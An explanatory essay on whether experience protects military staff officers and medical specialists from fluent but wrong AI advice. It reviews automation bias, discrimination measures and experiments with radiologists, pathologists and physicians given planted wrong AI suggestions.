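# Whether professional expertise protects officers from fluent but wrong AI advice

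## What it would mean for expertise to protect an officer

A military staff is the group of officers who prepare a commander's decisions. They write estimates of the situation, develop and compare candidate plans (called courses of action), and turn the one the commander chooses into an order. Staffs now use language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, to draft some of these documents, which are known as staff products. The models write well but sometimes make mistakes, and a wrong sentence looks much like a right one. The main safeguard is an officer who reads the draft and is expected to have the experience to catch the mistakes.

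Suppose a major with fifteen years' service reads a machine-written estimate. The format is correct, the terms are the Army's own, and the argument is well organized. But one line puts the enemy reserve three hours away when the road and vehicles would allow it to arrive in ninety minutes, and the recommended plan depends on the three hours. Would the major notice the error, and would a lieutenant be less likely to? Researchers who have tested radiologists, physicians and other professionals in similar situations disagree about how much experience helps. Both "experience" and "helps" can mean several things, and an officer can have one without the others.

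Faults of this sort turn up in real planning. Captains Chris Lajeunesse, Joseph Palazini and James Tulskie, writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, the US Army's academy, describe a training rotation in which their brigade staff used AI tools to produce three complete operations orders in about 23 hours each. The drafts contained wrong unit designations, inverted phase lines (map lines that units use to coordinate movement), plausibly named control measures that appeared nowhere in the order the staff had started from, and time-distance figures that were off by half an hour to an hour. The captains call the problem "hidden confidence". They say their section chiefs caught the errors, and they credit training and discipline. They may be right, but they had no count of any errors the staff missed and no comparison with a less experienced staff checking the same drafts.

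### What staffs use, and for what

In the United States the common tool is GenAI.mil, which the Pentagon opened to service members, civilians and contractors in December 2025. It offers Google's Gemini and, since 31 August 2026, versions of ChatGPT and Grok. The Department of War says the ChatGPT version supports "document-heavy unclassified work", including planning, policy, logistics and administration. Its Grok announcement gave a total of over 1.7 million unique users among more than 3 million personnel. *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’* (Harper, 2026) reports an official's estimate that some 500,000 of them use it almost daily, and a plan to put such models on the secret and top-secret networks. *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) gives a higher figure from the same week in September, which conflicts with Harper's. *1st Armored Division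 employs AI to sharpen combat edge* (Moore, 2026) describes a logistics section that saves roughly five days of preparation by generating first drafts of operation orders with an AI tool, and an operations section that uses AI to summarise briefings. An operations officer there says that people still refine every final product.

Allied forces have comparable tools. In 2025 British defence staff got Chat-MoD, which Soldier magazine's *Move over Chat GPT* presents as a secure chatbot for emails, summaries and research. Knighton (2026), in *Chief of Defence Staff Speech at London Tech Week*, announced an effort to automate operational planning, starting at the Permanent Joint Headquarters, though he called Britain's current military uses of AI small in scale and partly experimental. In France the Ministère des Armées has opened a platform called GenIAl.intradef to all its civilian and military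 staff. An officer quoted in the French civil service's Bibliothèque des initiatives says the aim is to use the time saved for the steps of staff work that need the most thought. In June, NATO (2026) declared its Maven Smart System fully operational in the technical sense. The system connects command systems across the alliance and can run models such as Mistral's. Drafting and summarising with AI now look routine, but generating courses of action does not yet. *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* (2026), from the Army Research Laboratory, still calls the laboratory's planning tool, COA-GPT, experimental.

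### Ways of going wrong with machine advice

Wrong advice is a machine recommendation or text that is false or unsound on the point that matters to the decision. A fluent error is wrong advice written in clear, confident, well-organised prose that gives no outward sign of the fault. The three-hour figure in the major's estimate is an example of a fluent error.

Automation bias means giving machine advice more weight than its accuracy and the other available evidence warrant. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), which compared West Point cadets with members of the public, divides the resulting errors into the usual two types. In a commission error, a person acts on wrong advice, as when the major copies the three hours into the order. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the machine did not flag it. For example, the estimate might leave out a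 bridge too weak for tanks, and the major might never check the bridges. Omission errors are probably harder to avoid, since there is no sentence on the page to doubt.

The opposite failing is algorithm aversion, which means rejecting machine advice that is right, or more reliable than one's own judgement. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the crew of the USS *Vincennes*, who shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after rejecting, on this account, their combat system's correct identification of it. They also argue that strong automation bias rules out strong aversion. That seems fair as a description of someone's general attitude, but the same officer can easily accept a bad estimate in one decision and reject a good one in the next.

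A better tool does not necessarily make an officer's job easier. Kahn and colleagues quote a review by Lyell and Coiera (2016), who found that people made more automation-bias errors when the help was consistently highly accurate than when its accuracy varied. An officer who has read forty sound estimates has little reason to check the next one closely.

### Why fluent text feels credible

Psychologists use the term processing fluency for how easily a person takes in information. Fluency is usually thought to affect belief because readers cannot check every claim, so they rely on cues such as ease. A statement that is easy to take in feels familiar, and familiar statements are often true. Readers also stop and look again at a clumsy sentence but not at a smooth one.

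Fluency is a somewhat useful cue when the writer is a person. A captain who has not understood the ground will often write a muddled paragraph about it, and an experienced major learns to treat muddle as a warning. That habit misleads with a language model, which can write just as clearly when it has the ground wrong. Correct military format may add to the effect, because an order with every heading in its proper place is easy to read for officers who know the headings.

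Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, also argue that people take the form of language as evidence of understanding. They cite research on witnesses in which listeners relied on a speaker's expressed confidence even when the testimony contained contradictions. They also cite evidence that the mere presence of an explanation can raise trust in a system's output, even when its content is random. Their main target is the "chain of thought", the intermediate text that a reasoning model generates before its answer and that many products show to the user in some form. This text reads like a colleague working through a problem, but it need not match the process that produced the answer. An officer who checks an estimate by reading the model's stated reasons may therefore only be comparing two fluent texts.

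All this is a reason to expect fluent errors to be hard to catch, but it does not measure how hard. Lack and colleagues make an argument and report no experiment of their own. The evidence they cite concerns confidence and explanations, which are related to processing fluency but distinct from it. None of that evidence comes from officers reading staff products.

### Four things that go by the name of expertise

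Task expertise is demonstrated skill at the judgement in question. A logistics officer has it for road marches if their estimates of march times have regularly been right. Years of experience are a rough and sometimes poor proxy for this skill, because time in a job builds it only if officers get practice and can find out when they were wrong. An infantry officer with twenty years of service, for example, may have planned only two river crossings.

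Rank and general professional education are even less closely related to the particular judgement. Promotion boards and staff colleges look for many qualities, and a colonel who has them all may never have calculated the fuel consumption of a tank battalion. Education does teach doctrine, meaning a military's published principles, terms, procedures and formats, but not every error breaks a doctrinal rule.

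AI literacy is knowledge of how AI systems work and fail. An officer who has it can know that language models invent plausible names and that names therefore need checking, but someone has to open the division's order to find out which name is invented. By contrast, a fuel specialist who knows nothing about language models may see at a glance that a fuel figure is impossible.

Researchers often have to study these together. Kahn and colleagues suggest that "military education and exposure to AI" can shape how people use machine advice, and West Point cadets have both, along with very few years of service. Comparing them with civilians therefore cannot show which part of their background accounts for what they do well. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), a study of 28 pathology experts, cites a theory that people with little task experience rely too heavily on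 automation, and an earlier finding that less experienced physicians changed their diagnoses more readily when a decision-support system disagreed. Both claims concern experience in the task, so they do not directly support a rule that the senior officer should check the draft. The captains from the training rotation want every headquarters to name a validator for each class of product, and on this reasoning the choice should depend on who is good at the judgements that product contains.

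### Measuring protection

The most direct measure is the share of wrong advice that people follow. An experimenter gives them faulty recommendations and counts how often their final answers match. Some of them would have made the same mistake alone, so measuring the advice's influence requires a baseline, such as a similar group that worked without advice.

Experimenters can avoid this problem by asking for a judgement before showing the advice. They can then count overturned judgements, those that were right before the person saw the advice and wrong after it. Rosbach and colleagues used this measure, which medical researchers call the acceptance of negative consultations. The rate depends on the denominator. Suppose that in 40 of 200 readings the reader was right at first and the machine was wrong, and that in 10 of those 40 the reader switched to the wrong answer. That is 5% of all readings,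 but 25% of the readings in which an overturn could have happened.

For answers in numbers there is a finer measure, the weight of advice:

$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{\text{final} - \text{initial}}{\text{advice} - \text{initial}}$$

If the major first estimates that the enemy reserve is two hours away, then sees the machine's estimate of three hours and settles on two and a half, the weight is (2.5 − 2) / (3 − 2), or 0.5. A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it fully. Rosbach and colleagues report from earlier research that people move about 30% of the way towards advice on average, while general practitioners assessing cancer risk with an AI system moved about 54%. A weight near 0.5 is often sensible, because averaging two independent and honest estimates tends to cancel some error. The weight is undefined when the first estimate equals the advice,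 and it falls below 0 or rises above 1 when people move away from the advice or overshoot it. Many researchers trim such values, which can hide how strongly people responded to the advice. A more basic limitation is that the weight doesn't show whether the advice was right.

Overturned judgements and the weight of advice can be measured only when someone has made an initial judgement, which limits their use for staffs. The brigade planner at the training rotation had made one, because he talked through his plan aloud before the tool turned it into an order. An officer who opens a machine's first draft may not have formed a view yet, in which case neither measure applies.

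The remaining measure, accuracy lost, is the simplest to report. It is the share of right answers without advice minus the share with wrong advice. Used alone, it can mislead badly because people who are rarely right unaided have little accuracy to lose, so they look resistant (a floor effect).

In an invented case, lieutenants and colonels each judge 100 hard problems, and the machine's advice is wrong on every one. The lieutenants are right on 20 without help. When they see the advice, they abandon all 20 right answers, so their accuracy falls by 20 percentage points. The colonels are right on 80 without help and abandon 24, so their accuracy falls by 24 points. A researcher who reports only the drop in accuracy could conclude that expertise makes people more vulnerable, even though the colonels kept 70% of their right answers and the lieutenants kept none.

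### Discrimination

An officer who rejected everything a machine wrote would never follow wrong advice, and would be no use as a reader. What a headquarters needs is discrimination, the ability to accept right advice and reject wrong advice, as distinct from a general readiness to do either. Signal detection theory, a branch of psychology and engineering that deals with telling signals from noise, supplies a measure called d′ ("d-prime"):

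$$d' = z(\text{share of wrong advice rejected}) - z(\text{share of right advice rejected})$$

The function z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 80% becomes 0.84, and 20% becomes −0.84. Someone who rejects right and wrong advice equally often has a d′ of zero, however suspicious or trusting they are.

Two hypothetical officers each read 200 estimates, of which 20 are wrong. The even-handed officer rejects 80% of the wrong ones and 20% of the right ones, so d′ is 0.84 − (−0.84), or about 1.68. The suspicious officer rejects 90% of the wrong ones and 45% of the right ones, so d′ is 1.28 − (−0.13), or about 1.41.

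| | Wrong estimates caught (of 20) | Sound estimates rejected (of 180) | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even-handed officer | 16 | 36 | 1.68 |
| Suspicious officer | 18 | 81 | 1.41 |

The suspicious officer catches two more faults and rejects 45 more sound estimates. This officer is more willing to reject estimates and somewhat worse at judging which ones to reject, but would seem the better expert to anyone who counted only the faults caught.

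A finding that experienced people rely less on a machine is ambiguous in the same way. Rosbach and colleagues found such a link among their pathologists. Lower reliance is good if the experienced pathologists held back mainly when the machine was wrong, and much less so if they held back regardless of whether it was right. Distinguishing the two requires an experiment that includes both right and wrong advice. If every recommendation is wrong, researchers cannot calculate d′, and someone who rejects all advice gets a perfect score.

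A commander also can't choose between the officers on d′ alone. The suspicious officer may be the better choice for an order that could send two battalions into each other's fire, if rejecting an estimate means spending ten minutes with a map. But if it means writing the estimate again by hand, 81 needless rejections could use up the time the tool was meant to save.

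## Radiologists and pathologists given wrong AI readings

Medical images are well suited to testing whether experience protects people from wrong machine advice, because researchers can establish the right answer for each image, recruit readers ranging from trainees to people with decades of practice, and plant wrong answers without harming patients. But the advice in these experiments is much simpler than a staff product. Most readers saw a category, a percentage or a mark on the image, whereas language models can explain a skin diagnosis in paragraphs. The results are therefore direct evidence about wrong advice but only indirect evidence about fluent wrong advice.

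### Wrong suggestions on mammograms

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms using BI-RADS, a standard set of categories that helps doctors decide what to do next for a patient. Each image came with a category supposedly suggested by an AI system. The first ten images were a training set in which every suggestion was correct. Of the remaining 40 suggestions, 12 were wrong.

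*AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, gives the sizes of the three experience groups and the average experience of the most senior group, which was more than 15 years.

| Experience | Radiologists | Correct after a right suggestion | Correct after a wrong suggestion | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
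| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% | 59.9 |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% | 56.5 |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% | 36.8 |

Long experience helped a good deal, since the gap in accuracy between cases with right and wrong suggestions was about two-fifths smaller for the most senior group than for the least. But the senior radiologists were still 37 percentage points less accurate when the suggestion was wrong, losing nearly half the accuracy they had when it was right. Dratsch told RSNA that he had expected the less experienced radiologists to be misled and was surprised that the veterans were too.

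The middle group did barely better than the beginners. If resistance to wrong advice grew steadily with practice, these radiologists should have scored roughly halfway between the beginners and the veterans. When the AI was right, the three groups scored within three points of each other, as the first column of percentages shows, so nobody could have told the veterans from the beginners by those cases alone. A headquarters that has had good results from its drafting tool may know just as little about which of its officers would catch a bad draft.

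The table also allows a rough estimate of d′, a measure of how well readers told right suggestions from wrong ones. A reader who was correct after a wrong suggestion must have rejected it, as must a reader who was incorrect after a right one. On this basis, d′ is at least 0 for the inexperienced group, 0.2 for the middle group and 0.8 for the very experienced group. These are minimum values because a reader can reject one wrong category and choose another wrong one, which the inexperienced readers may have done often. The very experienced readers rejected right suggestions no more often than the inexperienced did (about 18% against 20%), so their advantage looks like better judgement about which suggestions to reject rather than general suspicion of the machine.

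The finding depends on five veteran radiologists. Each saw 12 wrong suggestions and on average read between five and six of those images correctly, compared with two or three for the beginners. The published spread of scores implies a 95% range for accuracy on these images of roughly 34% to 57% for the veterans and 10% to 29% for the beginners. The difference is probably real, but its size is uncertain. The veterans may also have read more mammograms each week than the beginners, in which case practice at the task would explain the difference as much as length of service does.

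The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave every reader a reason to trust the system. Every group started this way, so the experiment can't show how much it mattered. Studies of highly reliable aids in aviation provide more direct evidence about vigilance. But nearly a third of the later suggestions were wrong, far more than a hospital would tolerate in a product, so an alert reader had many chances to become wary.

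A more serious limitation is that the reported results include no unaided readings. The gap in accuracy between readings with right and wrong suggestions therefore combines the help from right advice with the harm from wrong advice. The results still show that veterans did better than beginners when the advice was wrong, but they don't establish that wrong advice harmed veterans less, because beginners may have been less accurate without any advice.

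### Specialists and other physicians

Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021), in *Do as AI say*, compared 138 radiologists with 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine, who often look at chest X-rays but have less training in reading them. Each participant received eight X-rays, each with written findings and a diagnosis. Six of the diagnoses were right and two were wrong. Human experts had prepared all of the advice, but the researchers told some participants that it came from an AI system and others that it came from an experienced radiologist.

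The radiologists were much better than the other physicians at telling right advice from wrong, but the drops in accuracy alone don't show this. With wrong advice, accuracy fell by about 40 percentage points for the radiologists, who started from a higher level, and by about 38 for the others. Gaube and colleagues counted an answer as correct if the physician accepted right advice or rejected wrong advice, so both rejection rates can be calculated from their figures. The radiologists rejected about half of the wrong diagnoses and only about 10% of the right ones, while the other physicians rejected about 38% of the wrong ones and 25% of the right ones. Those rates give a d′, a measure of discrimination, of roughly 1.3 for the radiologists and 0.4 for the others.

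Task expertise helped, but radiologists still accepted about half of the wrong diagnoses in their own field. They had some sense that the advice was poor, rating it about one point lower than correct advice on a seven-point scale, while the other physicians rated it only 0.4 points lower. Many radiologists evidently had doubts too weak to change their answers.

The radiologists also rated advice about half a point lower when they thought it came from an AI system, but this made no measurable difference to their accuracy. Stated scepticism about machines is therefore a poor guide to how someone will use them, and an officer who openly scorns the drafting tool may accept its estimates as readily as anyone else.

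Gaube and colleagues emphasise the variation between individuals. About 28% of radiologists accepted both wrong diagnoses and another 28% rejected both. Most of this pattern could be luck rather than a difference between gullible and critical readers, because if every radiologist had an even chance of catching each error, about 25% would miss both and 25% would catch both. No characteristic that the researchers measured, including years of practice and self-reported knowledge of AI, predicted who would follow wrong advice. But this was a weak test of whether long experience helps, since the radiologists averaged seven years in practice and more than two-thirds were under 35.

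The type of case also mattered. Two of the X-rays had abnormalities in places that readers are known to overlook, behind the heart and at the tops of the lungs, and on these readers were much more accurate with right advice than with wrong advice. Wrong advice may be most dangerous when it leaves out something the reader would have missed anyway. If the same holds for staffs, an estimate that leaves out a weak bridge is most likely to get past officers who seldom check bridges.

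### Whether experience predicts who gains

Neither experiment shows what the same people would have done without AI, but *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists* (Yu, Moehring and colleagues, 2024) makes that comparison. It uses data from 140 radiologists who assessed chest X-rays for 15 kinds of abnormality, sometimes with an AI system's probabilities in view and sometimes without. The radiologists also gave probabilities, and the researchers measured the error in each probability as its distance from a reference value on a scale of 0 to 100. The benefit of AI for a given radiologist was the reduction in this error.

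The benefit of AI assistance varied widely among radiologists, and some did worse with it. Years of experience, specialising in chest radiology and previous use of AI tools did not predict the benefit, either separately or combined. Skill at the task, measured by the radiologist's error without AI, was also a poor predictor.

*The Added Effect of Artificial Intelligence on Physicians’ Performance*, an earlier systematic review of chest imaging, lists several studies in which less experienced physicians gained most from AI and others in which more experienced ones did. The results may differ partly because some physicians had more room to improve. In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, another online experiment with radiologists and other physicians, the radiologists were already so accurate on most cases that good advice could add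 little.

In Yu and colleagues' data, the quality of the AI's advice predicted how much radiologists benefited from it. When the AI's probability was within 20 points of the reference value, radiologists' error fell by about 0.7 points on average. When it was more than 80 points off, their error rose by about 17 points. Mistakes that large were very rare (371 assessments, compared with about 176,000 in the most accurate range), but the radiologists did not filter them out.

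This seems to contradict Dratsch and colleagues, but the two teams measured different things. Yu and colleagues tested whether experience predicts the net effect of AI over all its outputs, nearly all of which were good. A veteran who resists bad predictions but also ignores some good ones could get the same net benefit as a beginner who accepts everything. Yu and colleagues also split radiologists at the median of six years' experience, which groups someone with seven years with someone with thirty, while Dratsch and colleagues saw a clear advantage only among people with very long experience. The result from Yu and colleagues is strong evidence that seniority does not predict who will benefit most from a tool, but much weaker evidence about who will catch the tool's mistakes.

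Radiologists who were better without AI were generally still better with it. If the aim is the most accurate final product, it therefore makes sense to choose the person who is best at the task, even if wrong AI advice changes that person's work as much as anyone's.

### Prompts that may have hurt the best readers

An older study of mammography raises a more uncomfortable possibility. Fifty British professionals had each read 180 cases twice, once alone and once with ImageChecker, a program that marked suspicious areas on a digitised film. The original researchers found no significant overall effect and no evidence that the program affected able and less able readers differently. Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013), in *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions*, went back to the data and sorted both the readers and the cancers. They rated each reader's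 skill without the program as

$$\text{discriminating ability} = \text{share of cancers recalled} - \text{share of healthy cases recalled}$$

where recalling means calling the patient back for more tests. Someone who recalls both at the same rate scores 0, and a perfect reader scores 1. The actual scores ran from 0.37 to 0.76. A cancer counted as difficult if at least half of the readers missed it when they worked alone.

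The program raised detection of the 45 easier cancers by 1.6 percentage points among the 44 less discriminating readers. Among the six best readers, it lowered detection of the 15 difficult cancers by 14.5 points, from about 40% to about 26%. That is below the 29% of difficult cancers that the other 44 readers found unaided.

One explanation is an omission error. The program marked only four of the 15 difficult cancers, and a film without a mark may have reassured readers who would otherwise have kept looking. This would have affected the best readers most, because they were finding cancers that the program missed. But when Povyakalo and colleagues looked separately at the cancers with wrong prompts, they found no significant effect on the best readers, so the explanation is still a guess.

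Regression to the mean is another reason for doubt. Readers' scores vary by luck from one session to the next, so a group chosen for its high scores in the unaided session will include some people who scored well by luck. They will tend to score lower in the other session whatever the program does. Povyakalo and colleagues thought this had little influence, because discriminating ability did not correlate significantly with the share of cancers a reader found. That argument is weak, because the correlation came close to significance and the ability score includes the detection rate from which they measured the fall.

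Measuring radiologists' unaided skill and the benefit they get from AI on the same cases can be misleading. Yu and colleagues avoided this by using a separate set of cases for each. When they used the same cases for both, a strong but false pattern appeared in which weaker radiologists gained more from AI and stronger ones gained less. Povyakalo and colleagues report much the same pattern, but they had no separate set of cases to check it on.

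The harm to the best readers was about 13 missed cancers in some 90 readings by six people. Povyakalo and colleagues chose the cutoff between the groups after seeing where the effect appeared, which makes their confidence interval of 3 to 26 points too narrow. They rightly call the analysis exploratory. The study doesn't establish that aids hurt the strongest readers most, but the effect is plausible, and a staff should not assume that its best planner is immune.

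### How far the older results still apply

ImageChecker received American approval in 1998 and is an early predecessor of current systems. The age of the technology matters less for the Dratsch and Gaube studies, because their participants used no working diagnostic AI. Researchers planted the errors, so the experiments tested how people respond to a wrong answer rather than the quality of a particular product. Newer systems may make fewer errors or less recognisable ones, and either change could make their errors harder to catch.

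Follow-up work in mammography has begun to supply the missing unaided readings. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a pilot study in which radiologists read images alone and then with AI, while researchers tracked their accuracy, reading time and how they searched the image. The researchers stress tuning the system's thresholds and making its prompts more accurate, which doesn't depend on the reader's seniority. Pascal Baltzer, a radiologist whose editorial on the Dratsch experiment is reported by Diagnostic Imaging, puts more weight on training, benchmarking and continuous feedback. Feedback seems especially important, because readers can hardly learn to recognise a system's mistakes if they never find out which answers were wrong.

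### Right judgements overturned in pathology

The most recent of these experiments, which Rosbach and colleagues published in March 2026, used a working AI system. Twenty-eight pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images, which helps laboratories decide whether a sample is fit for genetic testing. They judged 20 images without AI and, two weeks later, the same images with the AI's estimates. The system was highly accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest.

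The researchers counted an estimate as right if it fell on the same side of a 25% tumour-cell threshold as the true value. One common genetic test requires that level. In 38 of the 560 assessments with AI, or about 7%, an expert who had been right alone followed the AI to the wrong side. In 29 others, an expert who had been wrong followed it to the right side. The AI therefore brought estimates closer to the true values on average, but at the threshold it led experts into more errors than it corrected.

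The 7% is a share of all AI-assisted assessments, so the rate must be higher among the judgements that the AI could have overturned. But people estimate cell percentages inconsistently by eye, and some experts might have crossed the threshold on a second look without advice. A second unaided round would have shown how often that happens.

Half of the images in each round came with a ten-second countdown. Overturned judgements were equally common with and without it, at 19 in 280 assessments each, but the errors in those cases seemed to be larger under time pressure, averaging about 28 percentage points compared with 19. Reliance on the AI also rose with the countdown, from 0.48 to 0.54 on a scale from 0 to 1, a statistically significant difference. The increase in error is less certain than the increase in reliance because it comes from two sets of 19 cases in which the size of the error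 varied greatly.

Rosbach and colleagues note that a countdown differs from the pressure of ordinary pathology, which comes from the number of samples waiting. The pressure in staff work is probably more like that backlog. An officer with six annexes to check before midnight can decide to skip one altogether, and timing each image does not measure the effect of that choice.

### Less reliance and better discrimination

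The pathologists' reliance on the AI fell by 0.06 with each step up a four-level scale of experience, from under five years in the field to over 15, for a total drop of 0.18. Pathologists who were more confident in their unaided judgements also relied on the AI slightly less, while those who were more confident in the judgements they made with it relied on it more. A reader's certainty after seeing a draft is therefore no evidence that the draft is sound.

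It is easy to read the result for experience as protection, but the way the researchers measured reliance makes this doubtful. They used a variant of the weight of advice:

$$\text{reliance} = \frac{|\text{final} - \text{initial}|}{|\text{final} - \text{advice}| + |\text{final} - \text{initial}|}$$

This measure always lies between 0 and 1, but it does not account for the direction in which a person's estimate moved. Suppose a pathologist first estimates 40%, the AI suggests 50%, and the pathologist's final answer is 30%. The pathologist moved away from the advice, yet the formula gives a reliance of 0.33. Someone whose estimates vary between sessions will therefore appear to rely on the AI even if they ignore it. Experienced pathologists could score lower partly because their estimates vary less.

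Even a perfect measure of reliance would not show whether relying less on AI makes pathologists more accurate overall. Suppose one pathologist moves 50% of the way towards any advice and another moves 30%. In the first image, the true value is 20%, both initially estimate 40%, and the AI correctly suggests 20%. They finish at 30% and 34%, so their errors are 10 and 14 points. In the second image, the true value is again 20%, both initially estimate it correctly, and the AI wrongly suggests 40%. They finish at 30% and 26%, so their errors are 10 and 6 points. Both are 20 points off in total, because the less reliant pathologist's error was 4 points larger when the advice was right and 4 points smaller when it was wrong.

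A pathologist who could tell good advice from bad might move 70% of the way towards the good advice and 10% of the way towards the bad. The errors would then be 6 and 2 points, although this pathologist's average reliance, 40%, lies between the other two.

As a group, the experts showed some ability to tell good advice from bad. The AI's advice had a weight of 0.74 in their final answer when it was closer to the truth than their own first estimate, and 0.30 when it was further away. This difference probably overstates their ability, because someone whose first estimate was badly off by chance would tend to come closer to the truth on a second look anyway. Bad advice still had considerable influence on people who had been nearer the truth without it. Rosbach and colleagues did not break this comparison down by experience, so it is unknown whether the senior pathologists relied less on the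 AI mainly when it was wrong. The researchers warn that experienced people may make too little use of accurate advice.

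## Physicians given wrong advice written by a language model

The AI mostly gave readers of mammograms and tissue slides a category or a number. A language model also gives reasons, which could help an expert find a mistake or make the mistake more convincing. Two research teams have given physicians wrong advice written by a language model, and their main conclusions conflict. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* that primary care physicians resisted the wrong advice. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (trial registered in 2025 as *Trust or Verify?*) concluded in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* that errors in a chatbot's advice made physicians much worse at diagnosis, even though all had taken a course on AI.

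Both conclusions are less secure than they sound. The physicians who seemed resistant were so rarely right on their own that wrong advice could hardly lower their scores. The trial in which physicians seemed vulnerable had no group without AI, so nobody knows how well they would have done without it.

### A language model explaining a wrong diagnosis

Xu and colleagues ran two online studies. In the first, 623 lay people looked at photographs of skin and decided whether each showed a melanoma, a dangerous cancer, or an ordinary mole. Each person judged 12 images, and the AI's prediction was right on ten and wrong on two. In the second, 153 primary care physicians and 320 medical students had a harder task. They typed their top three diagnoses for each of 12 images, most of which showed one of four conditions, such as eczema or Lyme disease. The AI was right on about 80% of these images.

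The researchers randomly assigned participants to different forms of advice. Some saw only the AI's diagnosis and its stated confidence. Others also saw a heat map of the image regions behind the prediction, a few similar images with the same diagnosis, or an explanation in words. Some participants judged each image before seeing the advice and could then change their minds, while the rest saw the advice from the start.

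A separate AI system made the diagnoses, and GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that can process images, wrote the explanations. The researchers told GPT-4V the diagnosis and asked only for a short list of visible reasons for it, so when the diagnosis was wrong, GPT-4V justified another system's mistake. This is an efficient way to produce fluent errors, but a chatbot that explains its own answer might hedge more. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their instructions may have made the explanations sound more confident.

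The wrong explanations relied more often on features that were only partly present or hard to see than on invented signs of disease, which were rare. In one case, the AI mistook an unusual but benign mole for a melanoma and cited the mismatch between the mole's two halves. A reader who checked the picture would have found some support for that explanation. A staff estimate can go wrong in the same way, by listing true facts about the ground that do not support its conclusion.

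The researchers collected their data in 2024, and GPT-4V is now several generations old. Newer models would probably write more specific explanations, which might make wrong explanations more persuasive or give experts more details to check.

### What happened to accuracy

Lay people were right on 69.7% of images without AI and 75.8% with it. The physicians' first diagnosis was right 11.5% of the time without AI, and this rose by 21.5 percentage points with it. The table gives the changes for each form of advice, in percentage points.

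| Form of advice | Lay people, AI right | Lay people, AI wrong | Physicians, all images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +25.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +21.6 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +21.0 |
| Language-model explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +17.7 |

Among lay people, written explanations had the largest effect, both when the AI was right and when it was wrong. They seem to have made people follow its advice more in either case. The gap between the effects of right and wrong advice was significantly wider with written explanations than with a bare prediction. But the extra harm when the advice was wrong, about six points, was not statistically significant on its own. The experiment is therefore better evidence that fluent explanations increase deference than that they increase harm by any particular amount.

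The AI was right on 10 of the 12 images, so lay people still gained most on average from the written explanations. On these figures, written explanations produce better average results than predictions alone whenever the AI is right more than about 58% of the time. A headquarters that compared drafting tools by average results could therefore choose the one that misleads its officers most when it is wrong.

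By contrast, wrong advice in any of the four forms changed physicians' accuracy by no more than about two points, and none of the changes was statistically significant. Physicians given a wrong prediction with a written explanation were 2.8 points more accurate than those given the wrong prediction alone, but the 95% interval ran from 9.3 points worse to 14.9 points better. They were about one point less accurate than physicians who saw similar images or a heat map, also with wide intervals. The quality of the explanation, as rated by three dermatologists, made no significant difference.

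A supplementary analysis seems to contradict this. Among physicians who saw only a prediction, accuracy was 35 points lower when the advice was wrong than when it was right, which Xu and colleagues describe as a drop in performance. But right advice raised accuracy a great deal, so the gap mostly reflects the absence of that benefit. It does not show that physicians given wrong advice did worse than they would have done alone.

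The physicians' confidence also matched their accuracy better when they had written explanations. The correlation between the two was 0.08 without AI and 0.49 with the explanations. Even when the AI was wrong, confidence matched accuracy better with written explanations than with the other forms of advice. Among lay people, wrong advice with a written explanation made the match worse. This is some evidence that the physicians read the explanations more critically, but they gave very few right answers on the images where the AI was wrong, so any correlation there is fragile.

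### Too few right answers to lose

The physicians' apparent resistance could be a floor effect. Across the four main conditions, each of the 153 physicians saw two images with a wrong prediction, which makes 306 judgements. If the physicians were as accurate on these images as on the others, they would have been right in about 35 of those judgements without AI, or about nine for each of the four forms of advice. The finding that physicians resist fluent explanations therefore depends on roughly nine right answers that the explanations could have changed to wrong ones.

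The lay people started with much higher accuracy than the physicians, so their accuracy could fall much further. Wrong advice with written explanations lowered it by 21.1 points from about 70%, a loss of roughly 30% of their right answers. The same proportional loss would have lowered the physicians' accuracy by only 3.5 points, which a study of this size would probably not have detected.

Accuracy also doesn't change when a physician switches from one wrong answer to another. Suppose a rash is ringworm, a physician first calls it eczema, and the AI wrongly suggests Lyme disease. If the physician switches to Lyme disease, the score is zero before and after, even though the physician followed wrong advice. The physicians' first diagnosis was wrong almost nine times in ten without AI, so most cases of following wrong advice would have been of this kind. A count of how often they adopted the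 AI's wrong diagnosis would be much more informative than the change in accuracy.

The physicians also adopted many of the AI's correct diagnoses. The share of cases in which one of their three diagnoses was right rose from 16.1% to about 60% with AI. Zewe, in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, quotes Xu's view that clinicians already have a diagnosis in mind and check the AI against their training, so they catch bad explanations. That is hard to reconcile with the fact that these physicians' own diagnoses were usually wrong. Still, people often recognise an answer they could not have produced, and a physician may be able to rule out Lyme disease without knowing what the rash is. Xu's explanation could be right, but these results are weak evidence for it.

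### Whether the medical students settle the matter

Lay people and physicians did different tasks, so Xu and colleagues made a fairer comparison between physicians and the medical students. The students relied on the AI more than the physicians did, whether it was right or wrong. The researchers classed participants as "deferential" if they were right only on images where the AI was right. After adjustment for other characteristics, the deferential share was 6.7 percentage points lower among physicians than among students (95% interval 0.4 to 13.0).

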